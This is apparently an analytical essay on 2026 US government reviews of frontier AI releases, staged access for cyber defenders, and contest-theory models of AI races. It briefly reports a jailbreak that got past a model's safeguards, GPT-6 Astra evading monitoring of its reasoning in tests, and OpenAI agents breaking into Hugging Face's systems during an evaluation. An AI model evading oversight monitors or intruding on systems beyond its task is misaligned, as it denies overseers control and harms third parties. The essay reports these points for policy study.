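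The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models.

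If that is right, the government's action cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 because of something people could already do with other models. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, and the government's public explanation was much less detailed. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. His statement leaves unclear what level of risk had justified the controls and what change persuaded officials to lift them.

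Anthropic's one technical change was to train a new classifier, a small automated system that checks requests and answers, to detect the technique in the Amazon report. The company said that the classifier's success rate was over 99% and that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. But the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. An older model, Opus 4.8, handles the requests it blocks.

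The trouble arose partly because companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, have started to draft one. They propose scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A shared scale might have let the two sides debate that score before anyone shut the model down.

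### GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched its next model family, GPT-5.6, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Its three models were Sol, Terra and Luna, with Sol the strongest. OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, that it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request and had told the government who they were. The partners could use the models through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex, but the models were not yet available in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not name the partners in the announcement or explain how it had chosen them.

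OpenAI's safety policy doesn't seem to have required this stage, because Sol was below the Critical threshold for cyber capability. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI did justify a phased release on the grounds that tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

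OpenAI also held back the two weaker models during the preview. It described Terra as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which customers could already use, so the security case for delaying Terra was less clear than for Sol. All three models did better on a test of exploiting software flaws when they had more time to reason, which may be why OpenAI held them back together.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but criticised it in the same announcement. It said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and defenders. Quartz (2026) reported that the stage ended on 9 July, after 13 days, when the Trump administration approved a broad release. Federal agencies had been evaluating the model during this stage.

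OpenAI published a system card for the GPT-5.6 preview before the public could use the models. Anthropic had also published one for Mythos Preview while access was restricted. Rivals, would-be attackers and defenders could therefore all read about the models' capabilities, but only the chosen group could try the models.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6 Astra, did cross the Critical threshold. Under the company's policy, a model crosses it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes an expert-led test in which Astra took over a computer after the machine's browser opened a single web file. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

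A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, so the restrictions on Astra began inside the company and applied to OpenAI's own staff as well as customers. The visible restrictions on GPT-5.6 had been on customers. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved in the break-in. The company held back a larger training run until 28 August. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

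The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme. ChatGPT's paying users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explained that OpenAI started with businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* records that customers could use the model in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the programming interface by the following week. The businesses therefore had very little time, about a week, to make repairs before the wider release.

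OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions for longer. At first, only a small group of testers could use them. OpenAI planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue, an access level at which models refuse fewer requests from verified defenders. In a later guide to the programme, OpenAI listed four other models under Daybreak Blue and put Astra under standard access. The list may have been incomplete, but it suggests that the wider group of defenders still could not use these functions.

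Organisations apply to OpenAI for this kind of access, whereas Anthropic picked Glasswing's launch partners. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. It does not approve everyone, but the application process gives small firms some chance of getting access. Approved organisations may use the access only for their own internal security work.

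Everyone else gets Astra with its safeguards on. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers, would have to catch the rest. OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions while it works, and can stop it automatically. Astra sometimes evaded this kind of monitoring in tests where OpenAI told it to. Withholding a function through safeguards is therefore weaker than withholding the model itself from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

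### How voluntary was the system?

The framework in Executive Order 14409 was not due until August and did not yet exist when the government intervened in June. What happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 shows how officials behaved while designing a voluntary system, but not how the finished system works.

The government used export controls to force the suspension of Anthropic's models. The order's ban on licensing did not prevent this because it limits only what officials can do under the order. A company could decline to join the voluntary framework and still lose its foreign customers, or all of its customers if it couldn't tell which were foreign.

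GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. OpenAI described a request and criticised the process in public, but it had just seen the government shut a competitor out of the market. It said it was complying because this was "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected a refusal to delay broader release more than the preview did. De Mooy similarly thinks that the government applied pressure that summer and that the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

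On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic published a list of commitments. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised officials expanded early access and staff to help them test the models and their safeguards. It also promised computing power for government research and advance copies of its threat reports. Pressure may explain some of these commitments, but the company had worked with federal testers for nearly two years and said in the same post that it wanted binding rules for all frontier developers. We can't tell from its public statements what it would have offered without the suspension.

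OpenAI attributed Astra's delays and restrictions to its own policy. It did not mention a federal review in either of its September posts on the model's safety, and we don't know whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The phrase slightly overstates the case, because no general rule made it illegal to release a model without approval. But a developer might prefer real licensing, because an applicant for a licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by some date and appeal a refusal. During the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to wait for official approval without any of those protections.

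The lack of criteria also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. Shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. The dispute doesn't show that the June controls were retaliation, but it gave officials a particular reason to explain them, and they explained very little.

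### The secret framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials planned to discuss it with industry on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments.

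De Mooy accepts that governments should review models with advanced cyber capabilities before release, but she objects that nobody can judge a process without knowing its rules. She proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

Her first question is what makes a model covered, and the case for secrecy is strongest here. A developer that knows the test can train a model to do well or badly on it. Even if nobody intends to cheat, answers to public tests can end up in training data. After Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, OpenAI worried about this kind of contamination and built a private version from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before. Publishing the full results before the maintainers had fixed the flaws would have helped attackers. Publishing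 an NSA test might also reveal which attacks the agency considers difficult, and so something about its own abilities.

De Mooy would therefore let the methods stay classified but publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence. She compares this to export rules for encryption, which for decades used published key lengths while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The comparison works less well for the threshold itself, because a company can read a key length off its own design but has to measure cyber capability, and the result depends on the test. If Alder didn't know the NSA's test, it couldn't be sure whether Heron would cross the threshold, however clearly the government described it.

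To get around this, she suggests using a public measure such as training compute only to decide which models the government examines, and then applying the classified tests. Alder would know before training finished that Heron faced a review, but not the outcome. The government would have to examine some harmless models, and it would need other triggers for dangerous ones that used little compute or gained new abilities after their main training.

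The other four questions are about procedure, where secrecy is much harder to justify. One is how long a review can last. The order allows up to 30 days, but when De Mooy wrote in August, nobody outside the process could say when the 30 days began, what would justify an extension or what happened at the end. She wants the developer to be free to release the model when the time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

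She also asks who gets early access and by what criteria. Roughly 100 organisations had it at the time, and the government had not published the basis for choosing them. Researchers, small firms and civil society groups have little chance of negotiating early access for themselves. If the criteria were published, they could at least argue that they qualify.

Her fourth question is how a developer can contest a decision. She wants a written explanation, a stated way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. Under those rules, Anthropic could have presented its tests of other models to an authority that had not imposed the controls.

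Finally, De Mooy asks what the public will learn and when. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. She proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and that it promptly announce any restriction. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would send the framework back to Congress.

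## Does early access for defenders reduce harm?

Early access can reduce the harm from software attacks if defenders fix flaws and users install the fixes before attackers get an equally good model. The most detailed case for early access is in a 2026 game-theory paper, and the best practical example is Mozilla's repair of 271 flaws in Firefox. Elsewhere, repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. The argument is much weaker for dangers such as biological weapons, where there may be nothing to repair.

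### The game in *The Oracle's Gambit*

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues study an AI company with a new model that helps people both attack and repair software. The company moves first and has three options. Under public release, the defender and the attacker get the model at the same time. Under pre-release, the defender gets it immediately and the attacker gets it after W rounds of one week each. Under embargo, both keep using the previous model.

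The defender and the attacker then race to patch or exploit flaws in software that people already use. The defender must detect a flaw, build a patch, test it and ship it, while the attacker only has to detect it and build an exploit. Users install the patch gradually over nine weeks, and the attacker can attack every week until everyone is protected. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

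Each side attempts one step per round. Each step has its own fixed probability of success, called a capability rate, and a newer AI model raises all of these rates. At a rate of 0.25, a step takes four rounds on average. Shipping a finished patch always succeeds.

An attack on a flaw that nobody has patched costs the defender one unit of damage per round, and less as users install the patch. Defender welfare is the total damage, counted as a negative number, minus a small cost for the defender's work. The company's payoff is:

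payoff = defender welfare − (cost of delay per round × rounds of delay)

A longer window gives the defender more time, but every week of it is a loss for the company. Landolt and colleagues work out the outcome of the race under each possible window and find the window with the highest payoff.

### Why the gap matters

Only pre-release gives the defender a better model than the attacker, since public release and embargo both leave them with the same one. The table gives a rough estimate of the benefit, assuming that each step takes 1/rate rounds and shipping takes one round. The first three rows use the paper's two hypothetical models, with every rate set at 0.64 for the old model and 0.74 for the new one. The other rows use the paper's estimates for two real models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

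| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Rounds to ship a patch | Rounds to build an exploit | Defender's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.6 behind |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 behind |
| 0.74 | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 behind |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 1.5 behind |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 | 3.1 behind |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 1.5 ahead |

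With both pairs of models, the defender does best when it alone has the new one. With the invented pair, releasing the new model to both sides helps the defender slightly, because it speeds up three of the defender's steps and only two of the attacker's. With the real pair, public release doubles the defender's deficit, because Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits.

This simplified calculation leaves out luck, delays in installing patches and the attacker's chance to learn from them, and with the invented rates it does not reproduce the paper's finding on equal release. In the full game, as both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race because both sides become more capable but the defender gains almost nothing. If the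 defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, defender welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

They attribute the Red Queen's race to the defender's longer list of steps, but their estimates suggest that it also arises because models have improved more at building exploits than at building patches. When both sides use GPT-4o, the rough calculation puts the defender 4.6 rounds ahead, even though the defender's list is just as long. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated rate for building exploits rose more than sixfold, from 0.04 to 0.26, while the rate for building patches rose from 0.09 to 0.31. If a future model improved mainly at writing and testing patches, releasing it to everyone at once might help defenders.

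### Where the 80 to 95% comes from

The full game runs for 48 rounds, or about eleven months. The invented rates of 0.64 and 0.74 only illustrate how the best window changes with the losses caused by delay. Nobody has measured weekly success rates for real models, so Landolt and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.1 to estimate them. They gave it benchmark results and the models' system cards, had it play five security experts, and averaged the five sets of estimates.

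To allow for disagreement among the five, they drew 150 random sets of rates for each of four upgrades and solved the game for a single flaw. Pre-release was the company's best choice in 80 to 95% of draws. The share was lowest for the small upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and highest for the upgrade to Mythos Preview, where the median best pre-release window was 12 weeks. With two flaws to fix, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. In practice, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, although Fable 5's safeguards preserved some of the defenders' advantage.

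The 80 to 95% therefore measures how well the conclusion holds up when five versions of one language model give different answers, not the probability that pre-release would work in practice. Human experts might disagree more, and all five versions might make the same mistake.

Landolt and colleagues also fixed the cost of delay in these draws at 0.05 units a week, a twentieth of the damage from a week of attacks on one unpatched flaw. They chose this value from the range in which the choice of window is interesting. They report that pre-release remained best for Mythos Preview at the other costs they tried, but companies' real costs are unknown.

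The payoff formula also assumes that the company cares about the defender's losses as much as its own. With two flaws, the 24-week window improves defender welfare by 3.48 units and costs the company 1.2. If Alder bore only a tenth of the damage, the window would be worth about 0.35 to it and still cost 1.2, so Alder would rather release Heron immediately than wait 24 weeks. The result is better evidence of what would help defenders than of what a company will do. Landolt and colleagues accept that a company may choose a shorter window than society would want, and they leave competition between companies to later work.

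### What Mozilla did with Mythos Preview

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how the Firefox team scanned the browser with Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security bugs in version 148. The team then used an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Users received these fixes while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview from the public.

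Mozilla is close to the ideal defender in the game. It has a full-time security team and can find a flaw in its own code, fix it and send the update to users without asking anyone else.

The jump from 22 to 271 doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview was than the models attackers had. By then the team had more practice, and a later Mozilla post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, also credits other AI models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If that is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models they already had, and early access gave Mozilla little head start. There is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was better at carrying out attacks. Anthropic reported in May that it was the first model to complete both of the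 UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

Mozilla expects defenders to win in the long run. Attackers used to benefit from bugs that machines missed, because they could have experts spend months looking for just one. If machines can find all such bugs cheaply, defenders can remove them all, since a program has a finite number of bugs.

Mozilla's argument and the Red Queen's race cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other. The game lasts less than a year and begins with flaws already in use. Mozilla is describing a later time, when most old flaws are gone and developers can catch new ones before shipping their code. Some Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for such checks. Mozilla does see a risk that AI-written code will become too complex for people to understand, so that new bugs appear as fast as tools can find them. Unless that happens, early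 access matters mainly during the transition, while old flaws remain unfixed.

### The queue of repairs

Open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, has fared worse than Firefox. Anthropic scans this software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's public dashboard. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of these may be false alarms that need no patch, because Anthropic sent more than 3,200 of its reports without an outside check.

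Fixing software flaws is now harder than finding them. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had so many reports that they asked the company to slow down. Businesses had used Opus 4.7, a less capable but publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these businesses were mostly fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. A weaker model may therefore help a defender with enough staff more than a stronger model helps one with a backlog of unpatched flaws.

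The game includes at most three flaws, and the best early-access window for Mythos Preview doubled when the number of flaws rose from one to two. A volunteer with fifty reports to handle might need a longer window than any company would accept.

Poor severity ratings can make the queue harder to manage. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, also found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three other totals in November, mostly because of duplicate reports. The exact numbers are uncertain,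 but there is no sign in any of them that maintainers are keeping up.

More help with patching would probably do more good than more reports of flaws. When Landolt and colleagues varied the capability rates one at a time, the rates for testing and building patches had the largest effect on both attack success and defender welfare. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the fixes.

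Users still have to install the patches, and Anthropic's count doesn't show whether they have. Until they do, a published patch can help attackers find the flaw, even attackers who have only an older model. In the game, attackers stop using patches to find flaws if all users install them within about two weeks.

### Keeping attackers out and choosing defenders

The early-access window also does not protect against an attacker who gets the model early. Tech Brew (2026) reported that a group on the chat service Discord obtained Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located. The group reportedly used it continuously but not for cyberattacks. If an informal group could obtain the model on the first day, a hostile intelligence agency might be able to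 as well.

Defenders outside the programme would then be worse off than under a public release, which is the danger Commey described. According to Tech Brew's headline, the Discord group had access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

The game has only one defender, who can repair everything, so no one has to choose which defenders get early access. Anthropic had invited about 200 organisations to its programme by June, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the best tools. Its open-source scanning helps some of those outside the programme but also adds to their backlogs.

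The defender in the game can also see the attacker's progress on each flaw and repair the most urgent one first, which real maintainers can't do. Landolt and colleagues argue that this exaggerates the defender's strength without changing the case for pre-release, since the protection comes from having the better model. That seems right about which policy is best but not about how much it helps, because a maintainer who doesn't know which flaws attackers are working on will spend part of the window on less urgent ones.

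### Would a deadline help?

Software companies faced a similar question long before AI. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after 90 days. This delay gives the vendor time to write a patch, though a longer delay does not always produce a better one. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public body that sets the delay and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. They found that the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, and that the public body should shorten the delay to speed up the patch.

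*The Oracle's Gambit* leaves out this effect, because its defender works just as fast whether the window is two weeks or twenty. If real companies behave more like Arora's vendor, an early-access programme with no end date, like Glasswing, may let some of them put off repairs. An announced end date would put pressure on a slow company but would do little to speed up a volunteer already working through a queue.

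Deadlines for disclosing software flaws are also more flexible than model release dates. A researcher can give one struggling vendor another month without affecting anyone else, but when an AI company releases a model to the public, every defender's head start ends on the same day.

### Biology and persuasion

Landolt and colleagues recommend sequenced access for "dual-use" models, those useful for both attack and defence, but they tested the idea only on software. Software defenders can use a head start to make repairs that last after attackers get the model. If users in their game never installed patches, the defender's better model would be useless. Early access would still help during the head start, but only because the attacker lacked the new model, and an embargo would keep it from them equally well.

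Early access is less useful for defending against biological weapons than against software attacks. Defenders with early access to a model that could help design a pathogen might improve the screening of DNA orders or start work on tests and drugs. But a vaccine usually takes far longer than a few weeks to develop, test and distribute, and researchers may not know which pathogen to prepare for. When the early access period ended, most people would be as vulnerable as before. Strong safeguards, or withholding the dangerous capability altogether, would matter more than who gets access first.

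The benefit of early access varies more for persuasion. If a model can imitate a customer's voice, a bank with early access can stop accepting voices as proof of identity, which works much like a patch. No comparable fix exists for a model that is very good at changing people's political opinions. Early access might help social media companies detect the model's messages for a time, but propagandists could change them, and a warning to the public would protect only some of the people who heard it.

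## How do disclosure and the order of moves change a contest?

The game in *The Oracle's Gambit* has only one AI company. With two, how long each can hold a model back without falling too far behind depends partly on how hard the other is racing. Economists use contest theory to study how much total effort such rivals make, and how that changes when they learn more about each other or act in turn. In the standard two-player model, revealing how much each player values winning has little or no effect on total effort. The order of moves can matter much more. If one player values winning at 100 and the other at 60, total effort is 20% lower when the weaker player moves first than when both move at once, and 33% higher when the stronger player moves first.

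### Ludwig's model

Ludwig (2011), in *Contests*, compared four versions of the same contest. Two players spend effort x₁ and x₂ and value winning at V₁ and V₂. Each valuation is either high or low, with equal probability. Player 1 wins with probability

x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)

and its expected payoff is that probability times V₁, minus x₁. A player who spends twice as much as its rival therefore wins two times in three. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. It is not very decisive, because a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning only a little.

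The players move either simultaneously or in sequence, and their valuations are either public or private. A contest counts as simultaneous if the second player can't see the first player's effort before choosing its own, even if the first spends its money months earlier.

The same model can represent differences in ability. Suppose Alder and Birch both value winning at 100, but a unit of effort costs Alder 1 and Birch 1.67. Birch then behaves exactly like a company with Alder's costs that values winning at 60, because dividing Birch's payoff by its unit cost doesn't change which level of effort is best. A capability test score therefore reveals something like a valuation if it shows how cheaply a company can make further progress. But the score also shows how far the company has already come, which Ludwig's model doesn't cover because all its players start level.

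### The formulas

For public valuations, Ludwig uses results from Leininger (1993). If both players move at once, they spend

x₁ = V₁ × V₁V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)²  
x₂ = V₂ × V₁V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)²

Both players spend the same fraction of their valuations. The fraction is largest, at a quarter, when the valuations are equal, because they compete hardest when evenly matched.

To solve the sequential contest, start with the second player. Once it has seen x₁, its best reply is

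x₂ = √(V₂x₁) − x₁

or zero if that is negative. The first player can work this out, so it chooses the effort that pays best given the reply:

x₁ = V₁² / (4V₂)  
x₂ = V₁/2 − V₁² / (4V₂)

Total effort is therefore half the first player's valuation (V₁/2), regardless of the second player's valuation (V₂). These formulas hold if V₁ is at most twice V₂. If V₁ is larger, the first player exerts effort V₂ and the second exerts none.

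With private valuations, the players need to know how likely they are to be evenly matched. Let r be the probability that both have the same valuation, and let H and L stand for the high and low valuations. Malueg and Yates (2004) solved the simultaneous case, in which each player spends this fraction of its own valuation:

r/4 + (1 − r) × HL / (H + L)²

This is an average of what the player would spend against an equal rival and against an unequal one, weighted by how likely each is.

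The private sequential case is Ludwig's own contribution. A first player with valuation V, whose rival might instead have the other valuation W, spends a², where

a = (V/2) × (r/√V + (1 − r)/√W)

A second player with valuation V₂ then spends a(√V₂ − a). The formula applies as long as even a low-valuation second player would spend something, as in the example below.

### An example with valuations of 100 and 60

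Suppose each company values winning at either 100 or 60, with equal probability and independently of the other, so r is ½. The figures in the table are calculated from Ludwig's model.

| Moves | Valuations | Expected total effort | First player's expected payoff | Second player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Public | 38.75 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Simultaneous | Private | 38.75 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
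| Sequential | Public | 40.0 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Sequential | Private | 40.7 | 22.3 | 21.0 |

The first row is an average over the possible pairs. Two companies with valuations of 100 spend 50 in total, two with valuations of 60 spend 30, and a mixed pair spends 37.5. Mixed pairs occur half the time, so the average is 38.75. In the second row, each company spends 24.2 if its valuation is 100 and 14.5 if it is 60, which gives the same average total. Secrecy makes mixed pairs spend more and equal pairs spend less, and the two effects cancel.

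When companies move in turn and their valuations are public, they spend more, yet both expect to be better off. Ludwig's explanation is that the prize goes more often to the company that values it more, which outweighs the extra spending. When one company values the prize more than the other, it wins 62.5% of the time if both move at once. If they move in turn, it wins 83.3% of the time when it goes first and 70% when it goes second. The public shares in the companies' gain only if the company that most wants to win is also the one the public would want to win.

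Secrecy about valuations raises total effort further in the sequential contest. A first mover with a valuation of 100 would exert 41.7 units of effort against a rival whose valuation it knew to be 60, and 25 against one it knew to be at 100. If it doesn't know which it faces, it exerts 32.8. This discourages the weaker rival less than 41.7 would, so that rival exerts 11.6 instead of 8.3. Averaged over all pairs, secrecy lowers first movers' effort by about 0.4 and raises second movers' effort by about 1.0. The second mover ends up worse off than if both had moved at once.

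The highest total in the table is only 5% above the lowest, partly because Ludwig's designer fixes the order of moves before anyone knows the valuations.

The exact tie between the first two rows also depends on high and low valuations being equally likely. Serena (2021), in *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, showed that publishing valuations raises total effort if high ones are more common and lowers it if low ones are. When most players are strong, meaning they have high valuations, a weak player who can't see its rival expects a strong opponent who is preparing for an equally strong rival. This discourages the weak player, and publication would prevent that. When most players are weak, secrecy instead makes the strong ones try harder. With valuations of 100 and 60, though, the effect is tiny. Publication raises expected total effort from 45.1 to 45.2 if 80%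 of companies have the high valuation, and lowers it from 33.3 to 33.2 if 20% do.

Serena also found that revealing the valuations only when both are high produces more effort than either full disclosure or full secrecy. Two strong players then know they must compete hard. A strong player that is told nothing can work out that its rival is weak, but the weak rival doesn't know whether it faces a strong player, so it is less discouraged than it would be under full disclosure.

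### Who moves first?

The order of moves has a much larger effect once we know which company values winning more. Suppose everyone knows that Alder values winning at 100 and Birch at 60.

| Order | Alder's effort | Birch's effort | Total | Alder's payoff | Birch's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 23.4 | 14.1 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 8.4 |
| Alder first | 41.7 | 8.3 | 50 | 41.7 | 1.7 |
| Birch first | 21 | 9 | 30 | 49 | 9 |

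The difference comes from what Ludwig calls the commitment effect. A first mover can't take its effort back, so it can use that effort to influence its rival. By the best-reply formula, a player's effort rises with its rival's until the rival's effort reaches a quarter of the player's own valuation, and then falls. Birch's effort therefore peaks when Alder's is 15. Alder's effort is already 23.4 when they move simultaneously, so if Alder moves first and increases it, Birch reduces its own. Alder therefore raises its effort to 41.7.

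Alder's turning point is 25, well above Birch's 14.1. If Birch went first and spent more, Alder would spend more too. Birch does better to hold back, because Alder then spends less as well. Both save money and are better off than with simultaneous moves.

The two companies might choose this order themselves if each can commit to spending early or late. Birch does better by spending early whatever Alder does, and Alder then prefers to spend late. Economists have known since the early 1990s that unequal pairs can settle into an order like this, but the result is fragile. Baik, Lee and Lee (2022) studied three players with moderately different valuations and found that all of them choose the early date, so they move simultaneously. *Endogenous timing in general rent-seeking and conflict models* found that even two players may choose to move simultaneously if their choices affect the size of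 the prize. There are more than two AI companies, and their spending changes what winning is worth, so a regulator shouldn't expect them to settle into the calmer order on their own.

A regulator that imposes an order of moves needs to know the valuations. If it tosses a coin to decide whether Alder or Birch goes first, expected total effort is 40, the average of 50 and 30, which is worse than letting them move at the same time. If it knows the valuations and always sends the weaker company first, expected effort across all the pairs in the earlier example falls from 38.75 to 35.

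The first mover needs to know its rival's valuation too. If Birch goes first but thinks Alder's valuation is equally likely to be 60 or 100, it spends 11.8 instead of 9, and the total is 34.4 instead of 30. The second mover doesn't need to know its rival's valuation, because it can respond to the effort it sees. Publishing valuations doesn't change the average when the companies move at the same time, but when they move in turn, it makes a well-chosen order more effective and a badly chosen one more harmful.

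### What if a regulator wants less effort?

Ludwig considers a designer who wants more effort, such as an employer offering a promotion or the organiser of a sports event. That designer would choose sequential moves and private valuations, and could then get the same effort for a smaller prize than in the other settings.

A regulator worried about an AI race would rank the settings in the opposite order. If it didn't know the valuations, it would prefer simultaneous moves, and publishing the valuations wouldn't change the total. If the companies were going to move in turn anyway, it would prefer public valuations, which would lower the expected total from 40.7 to 40. The companies in the example would still choose sequential moves with public valuations. They and the regulator agree on sequential moves only when the regulator knows enough to have the weaker company move first.

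None of this by itself supports a rule about release dates. Suppose a regulator tells Birch to release its model in June and Alder to release Heron in September. Both companies could still spend heavily all spring without seeing each other's budgets, which would make the contest simultaneous. For it to be sequential in Ludwig's sense, Birch would have to fix its whole research budget and Alder would have to see it before choosing its own.

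The rule might still change how hard Alder and Birch race by changing how much winning is worth to each of them. If an early release wins customers, the right to go first makes winning more valuable to Birch and less valuable to Alder. To work out the effect, one would have to change the valuations and keep the moves simultaneous. A narrower gap between the valuations could make the race closer and more intense.

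For one company to truly move first, it would have to commit to a research budget that it couldn't later increase, but AI companies can usually raise more money or buy more chips when a rival pulls ahead. Ludwig notes that players in contests with several rounds can't commit to acting only once. She cites a two-round model by Münster (2009) in which strong players hold back at first so that their rivals will think they are weak. When the players see each other's first-round effort, they spend less overall and both gain. An AI company that expected rivals to study its early results might have the same reason to make those results look unimpressive.

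Effort in these models is also only effort to win. The models include neither safety testing that a company might cut to save time nor the risk of an outcome that is bad for everyone. The escalation game in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) does include that risk.

### Disclosing effort instead of valuations

A government could require companies to report their research spending instead of how capable they are or how much they want to win. Such a rule could create an order of moves, because companies that commit their money later would see what earlier ones had spent.

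*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) shows that making effort visible to later players raises total effort in contests among any number of identical players with no private information. An early player whose effort is visible has an extra reason to exert it, because it discourages later players. They do cut back, but by less than the early player adds. If they cut back by more, the early player could gain by adding still more effort, so it would not yet have reached its best choice.

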